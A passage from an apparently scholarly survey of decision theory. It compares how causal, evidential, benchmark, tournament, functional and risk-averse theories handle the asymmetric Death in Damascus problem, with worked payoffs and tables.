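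The objection is strong because Joyce's distinction makes no difference to the agent's prospects. A causal theorist can say without contradiction that the agent's options are the left vial and the right vial, and that picking is not a further option to evaluate. But the theory then permits either vial without assessing how the agent will arrive at one.

Schwarz's 2021 post raises a related difficulty for the idea that the man should remain undecided. Suppose Death correctly predicts 60% of firm decisions but always foresees how indecision will end. A man who makes up his mind has a 40% chance of survival, and a man who stays undecided has none. Schwarz finds it tempting to say that the man should just decide, and that it doesn't matter which city he chooses. With the present payoffs the choice would matter, because deciding on Damascus is worth 4 on average and deciding on Aleppo is worth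 3.

Arntzenius could reply that the equilibrium is only a state of belief, so there is no process of settling it for Death to predict. Schwarz answers by introducing Death's sister, who strikes down anyone who ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. If the man faces her, he should avoid reasoning his way to a credence of 0.449.

In a comment on the post, Gallow defended the narrower position that indecision should not count as an option. If it did, deliberational CDT would contradict itself when Death can foresee the outcome. The theory would give indecision a probability of 0, since it means certain death, but would also require the man to be undecided between the two cities. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an additional option. But he thought that it could still be the solution to a decision problem, and that any theory that recommends it must take its drawbacks into account.

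### Who does better on average

Critics can also compare the results of many imagined men in this position, with Death predicting where each will finally go. Those who always stay get 0.1 on average. Those who deliberate to equilibrium and then pick get about −0.35 on average, because 44.9% of them end up in Aleppo, though each expected 4.5 when he reached the tie.

The gap equals the cost of the journey multiplied by the share of men who make it. Raising the cost to 9 narrows the gap from 0.45 to 0.37, because only 4.1% of the men then go. The higher cost makes it harder to accept that going to Aleppo is permissible, but it also weakens the argument from results.

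A chance device that Death cannot predict changes the comparison. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* works out average results for the symmetric problem under four assumptions about what Death can foresee. With a journey that costs 1, and a coin toss on sale for less than 4.4, they become:

| What Death can foresee | Man who picks at the tie | Man who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the pick nor the coin | 4.5 | 4.5 minus the fee (tosses) |
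| The coin but not the pick | 4.5 | 0.1 (stays) |
| The pick but not the coin | −0.35 | 4.5 minus the fee (tosses) |
| Both | −0.35 | 0.1 (stays) |

In the top two rows, the man's own indecision works as a free and unpredictable coin, so the follower of CDT does better. In the third row, which is Ahmed's case, the follower of EDT does much better. In the last row, EDT does slightly better because its followers never pay for the journey, whereas the two theories do equally well in Schwarz's symmetric version. The original story is closest to the last row, since it has no coin and a Death who is 99% accurate about where the man ends up. If the man did have a free and unpredictable device, EDT would also tell him to use it, and the argument from results would no longer favour either theory.

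People who take one box in Newcomb's problem also end up richer than those who take two, so causal theorists have long had an answer to arguments of this kind. Lu reports two versions. Joyce argued in 1999 that the comparison is unfair because the predictor has given the two groups different options. One-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000. Gibbard and Harper said more simply that the predictor rewards predicted irrationality.

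Neither version explains the results in Damascus. A man's options are worth 0 and 9 when Death has correctly predicted that he will stay, and −1 and 10 when Death has correctly predicted that he will go. The average is 4.5 in both cases, and the better option is worth more to the man who goes. So those who stay do better, but not because they have better options or because Death is rewarding them.

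A causal theorist can still say that group averages do not show what any particular man would have gained by choosing differently. Almost every man who stayed would have done better in Aleppo, and almost every man who went would have done better in Damascus. But the two groups did not miss out by the same amount. A man certain he will stay thinks going would be better by 8.8, while a man certain he will go thinks staying would be better by 10.8. Deliberational CDT gives no weight to this difference, because it compares the cities only at the beliefs where they tie.

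## Theories that favour the pleasant city, and their costs, 2013 to 2026

Several philosophers have built theories that give weight to the difference between these two margins, 8.8 and 10.8. Their theories recommend Damascus, as EDT does, but recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does. Functional decision theory also recommends Damascus, but for a different reason, and it recommends taking one box. All of these theories conflict with principles that causal theorists find at least as plausible as the verdict for Damascus.

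### Choosing the smaller regret

David James Barnett calls one version of the idea "graded ratifiability". The ordinary test of ratifiability asks whether another act would look better once the agent has chosen, and the graded test also asks how much better. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, states a matching rule for two options. Let V_X(Y) be the causal expected utility of Y on the supposition that the agent has chosen X. The agent should do X rather than Y if and only if

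V_X(X) − V_X(Y) > V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X)

For the two cities, the figures are:

- Staying: 0.1 − 8.9 = −8.8
- Going: −0.9 − 9.9 = −10.8

Both are negative because neither city is ratifiable, but the one for staying is closer to zero. Podgorski, whose version makes Aleppo the pleasant city, says that the man will regret either choice but will have less regret if he chooses the pleasant city.

If the journey costs *c*, staying in Damascus falls short by 9.8 − *c* and going by 9.8 + *c*. The cities therefore tie if the journey is free, and Damascus has the smaller shortfall if it costs anything. The man's act probabilities don't affect these figures, because each is calculated on the assumption that he has made a particular choice. A deliberational causal theorist would instead evaluate both cities from the equilibrium, arguing that the man has used all his evidence only once he reaches it. Podgorski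 replies that the equilibrium settles what the man should believe about his choice, which does not obviously settle what he should do.

### Benchmark theory

Ralph Wedgwood had already proposed a theory with the same verdict in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, which appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2013. Wedgwood wanted to stay as close as possible to CDT while accommodating Egan's counterexamples. Like CDT, the theory compares the available acts only within each state of the world. Like EDT, it uses the probability of each state given the act. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, describes the calculation, in which the benchmark for a state is the average utility of the available acts in that state:

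B(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × (u(Sᵢ & A) − benchmark for Sᵢ)

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Staying, relative to the benchmark | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| Going, relative to the benchmark | 4.5 | −5.5 |

- B(stay) = 0.99 × (−4.5) + 0.01 × 5.5 = −4.4
- B(go) = 0.99 × (−5.5) + 0.01 × 4.5 = −5.4

These scores are half of −8.8 and −10.8, because the average of two options lies halfway between them. They also equal EDT's scores of 0.1 and −0.9 with 4.5 subtracted from each, because the benchmark is 4.5 wherever Death is. The asymmetric case therefore gives no reason to prefer either benchmark theory or EDT over the other.

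Newcomb's problem does separate them. The benchmark there is $1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and $500 if it is empty. In either state, taking both boxes beats the benchmark by $500 and taking only the opaque box falls short of it by $500, so benchmark theory recommends taking both.

Gallow's theory, from *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), gives a reason for treating Newcomb's problem and Asymmetric Death in Damascus differently. Gallow thinks agents who follow EDT manage "the wrong kind of news". In Newcomb's problem, taking one box brings the good news that the opaque box is probably full. Gallow thinks a rational agent should ignore such news about how things already are, and heed news about how much good her act would do compared with the alternatives. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, choosing either city brings bad news of this second kind, and the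 news is worse for Aleppo.

### Adding a third city

The rule for two options is hard to extend to three. Podgorski shows this with a story in which the man can also go to Babylon, where Death's brother tortures and kills visitors. If Death has predicted the pleasant city and the man sets out for Babylon, Death's sister will catch him on the road and hand him over to Death, which spares him the torture. If Death has predicted Babylon, he leaves the killing to his brother and spends the day in the pleasant city. The following payoffs adapt the story to Damascus, with a Death who always predicts correctly.

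| | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Go to Babylon | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Benchmark | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Babylon is never better than either of the other cities. But benchmark theory now gives Damascus −3, Aleppo −2 and Babylon −7, so it recommends Aleppo, whereas without Babylon it would have recommended Damascus. Adding Babylon lowers the benchmark for Aleppo more than the one for Damascus, which raises Aleppo's score relative to Damascus's.

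Wedgwood responds by leaving out options that "do not deserve to be taken seriously", including dominated ones, before calculating the benchmark. Podgorski objects that EDT could also reach the causal answer in Newcomb's problem if it were allowed to discard dominated options first. Podgorski also cites R. A. Briggs's point that a tiny improvement in one outcome can stop an option from being dominated. The option would then return to the calculation and distort it as before.

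Podgorski instead treats a decision as a tournament. The two-option rule is applied to each pair of options, and the results determine which options are permissible. Podgorski leaves open exactly how, but uses as an illustration the "top cycle", the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside the set. In the story above, Damascus beats Aleppo by −9 to −11 and Babylon by 0 to −6, so only Damascus is permissible.

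The tournament falls between EDT and CDT on whether to pay for Ahmed's unpredictable coin toss. With the usual payoffs and 99% accuracy, a man who has chosen the coin thinks staying would be better by 0.5 plus the fee. A man who has chosen to stay thinks the coin would be better by 4.4 minus the fee. The coin therefore beats staying if the fee is less than 1.95, and with any such fee it also beats going.

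Podgorski proves that theories that score each option using the V figures cannot avoid some influence from extra options. If adding an option never changes how such a theory ranks the others, its ranking of X and Y can depend only on V_X(X) and V_Y(Y), their scores under EDT. In the tournament, a new option never changes the result of a match between two existing options, but it can change the set of winners. For example, if Babylon beat Damascus and lost to Aleppo, the three cities would form a cycle and all would be permissible. With the top cycle, however, no extra option can make Aleppo permissible and Damascus impermissible, because Damascus would still beat Aleppo.

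### Knowingly choosing the best

In "Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?", Jack Spencer objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always rational to choose an option one knows to be the best available.

Podgorski illustrates the conflict with an agent who must choose box A or box B after an infallible predictor has foreseen her choice. If he foresaw A, he put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If he foresaw B, he put $1,000 in B, nothing in A and $1,000,000 in her bank account. Both choices are ratifiable, but A beats B by $10,000 if he foresaw A, while B beats A by only $1,000 if he foresaw B, so the graded rule requires A. Yet an agent who is about to take B knows that A is empty, so the rule implies that she is irrational to choose the box she knows is better.

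Podgorski does not think requiring A is clearly unacceptable, but mentions a variant that permits both options whenever both are ratifiable and compares margins only when neither is. The variant avoids the objection in this example and still recommends Damascus. In any case, Spencer's platitude does not directly support choosing Aleppo. A man who knows how reliable Death is cannot knowingly choose the better city, because choosing either city gives him strong evidence that the other is better.

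### The Sure Thing Principle

Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* raises a more general problem. The Sure Thing Principle concerns a proposition E that the agent's choice cannot causally affect. If A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true. Gallow's example is a bet on whether the world will end tonight. No money will change hands if it does, so a person can decide whether to bet by supposing that it won't.

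A weaker version of the principle applies only when A and B would lead to exactly the same outcome if E were false.

Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the acts using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. EDT, benchmark theory and the graded rule are stable in two-option problems, whereas orthodox CDT also needs the agent's act probabilities. Gallow then assumes that, for an agent who is neutral about risk, a stable theory's ranking depends only on the expected value of each act, calculated separately for each act the agent might have chosen. For the two cities, these values are 0.1, 8.9, 9.9 and −0.9.

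One step of Gallow's proof is enough to show why such a theory cannot keep even the weak principle and favour Damascus. Suppose Death may have lost his appointment book weeks ago, in which case the man will get the same outcome, worth 4.5, in either city. The man gives this a probability of 5/27, or about 18.5%, if he goes to Aleppo, and 0 if he stays. Otherwise the problem is unchanged. The expected values are now:

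| | If he has chosen to stay | If he has chosen to go |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Value of going | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The cities are now symmetric, so the theory must rank them equally. But the weak principle allows the man to ignore the possibility that Death has lost the book, because both cities would then lead to the same outcome. Without that possibility, the problem is the same as the original, so the theory must rank the cities equally there too. EDT and the graded rule both violate the principle, because they rank the cities equally in the new problem but favour Damascus in the original.

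Gallow's full result also covers stable theories that accept the tie. Suppose A is certain to be better than B in one unlikely state, and the agent otherwise faces a symmetric problem like the original Death in Damascus. Since the symmetric part is a tie, the Sure Thing Principle requires A. But an adjustment like the one above makes the whole problem symmetric, so the theory must also rank A and B equally, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only neutrality about risk and that an option is irrational if its best outcome is worse than every alternative's worst outcome. Gallow also rules out the weak principle by further assuming that the agent can ignore such irrational options.

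A causal theorist can count this against the theories that favour Damascus, but deliberational CDT has the same problem. In the example just given, the agent's deliberation ends with some credence in A and some in B, so both are permissible, although the principle requires A. Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's theories also violate the principle, even though they do not meet the definition of stability. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, but only because its advice changes with the agent's opinion of what she will do.

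### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in the 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results. If Death has predicted her by working out what the same function would produce, a different output would mean a different entry in his book. The expected utility of an act is then

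F(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | do(the agent's decision function outputs A)) × u(Sᵢ & A)

where "do" means setting the output to A and updating whatever depends on it. CDT sets the physical act instead, which leaves the entry as it was. With the usual payoffs, and a Death whose predictions depend on the function in this way, FDT gives 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for going.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the journey costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, reduce these to $1 and $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor in both papers, so deliberational CDT leads an agent to a credence of 49.95% that they will flee, whereas an FDT agent stays and saves the fare.

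FDT gives the same scores as EDT here, but the two theories treat other correlations differently. In one example from both papers, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who can predict her writes to say that either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites, while FDT recommends refusing, because the output of her decision function does not affect whether she has them.

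A causal theorist will object that the man's decision does not affect the entry in Death's book. If it lists Damascus, he would survive by going to Aleppo. Under FDT, if he went to Aleppo, the entry would have been different all along. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT makes the agent imagine a reliable predictor failing just when she changes her mind. But on the causal view, she has to consider that possibility, however unlikely, to work out what her act would cause.

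The disagreement is sharper in another of Levinstein and Soares's cases, where the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth 500, because she would get to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −1. Dying in either city is worth 0 and surviving there is worth 1,000. Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is waiting, but FDT recommends Olympus because she expects to die wherever she goes. Levinstein and Soares treat the case as a counterexample to CDT, but someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could equally use it against FDT. Podgorski's rule never favours Olympus over either city.

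FDT also lacks a full account of when a prediction depends on a decision function. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the theory requires reasoning about what would follow from a logical impossibility, a function having a different output from its actual one, and that nobody has a complete theory of such reasoning. They treat Death's appointment book as dependent on the agent's decision function because it reliably predicts her. But in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies only on eye colour, which happens to be an accurate guide to people's choices, they conclude that the prediction does not depend on the agent's decision function and that she should take both boxes.

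Gibbard and Harper's story specifies only that the predictions are highly reliable. If Death based them on something like eye colour, FDT would have to hold the entry fixed, as CDT does, and would lose its reason for favouring Damascus.

### Changing how the man deliberates or treats risk

Huttegger's deliberative version of EDT was meant to agree with CDT. It does in Newcomb's problem, since the agent ends up taking both boxes. Khan found that the theory gives no firm answer in the asymmetric case without further assumptions about how the man's beliefs change.

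Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays in Damascus, and *y* the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there. Staying is better than going by 10(*x* + *y*) − 9, so he leans towards Damascus if *x* + *y* is above 0.9 and towards Aleppo if it is below. Deliberation brings *x* and *y* together, but Huttegger does not specify where they meet. If they move at the same rate, their sum stays the same, so the usual figures lead to Damascus. If *y* instead fell from 0.99 to 0.01 while *x* did not change, he would end up in Aleppo.

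Khan thinks it is more plausible that *x* and *y* move equally, because both reflect Death's reliability and there is no more reason to keep one than the other. But if they do, the model only repeats EDT's original verdict, so it gives a causal theorist no new reason to favour Damascus. The model reaches the causal tie from the usual figures only if *x* and *y* move at unequal rates and the man's act probabilities change at just the right speed.

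Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, keeps CDT but allows the agent to be averse to risk. Solomon uses a rule from Lara Buchak that starts with an act's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. In the main example, the agent can take either one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box, he put $100 in the other, and if he foresaw the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, but a sufficiently risk-averse agent may take it because it is safe.

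Neither city is safe for the man in Damascus. If *a* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and *r* is the function that reduces the weight of a probability, the scores are:

- Staying: 10 × *r*(*a*)
- Going: −1 + 10 × *r*(1 − *a*)

With Solomon's example of *r*(*p*) = *p*², each city's score at equilibrium falls from 4.5 to about 2.0, but the cities still tie when *a* is 0.45, and the man's act probability for Aleppo is still 0.449. With the more cautious *r*(*p*) = *p*³, that act probability falls only to 0.432. Staying would become ratifiable only if the man were so averse to risk that he gave a 99% chance of survival only about a tenth of the weight of certain survival.
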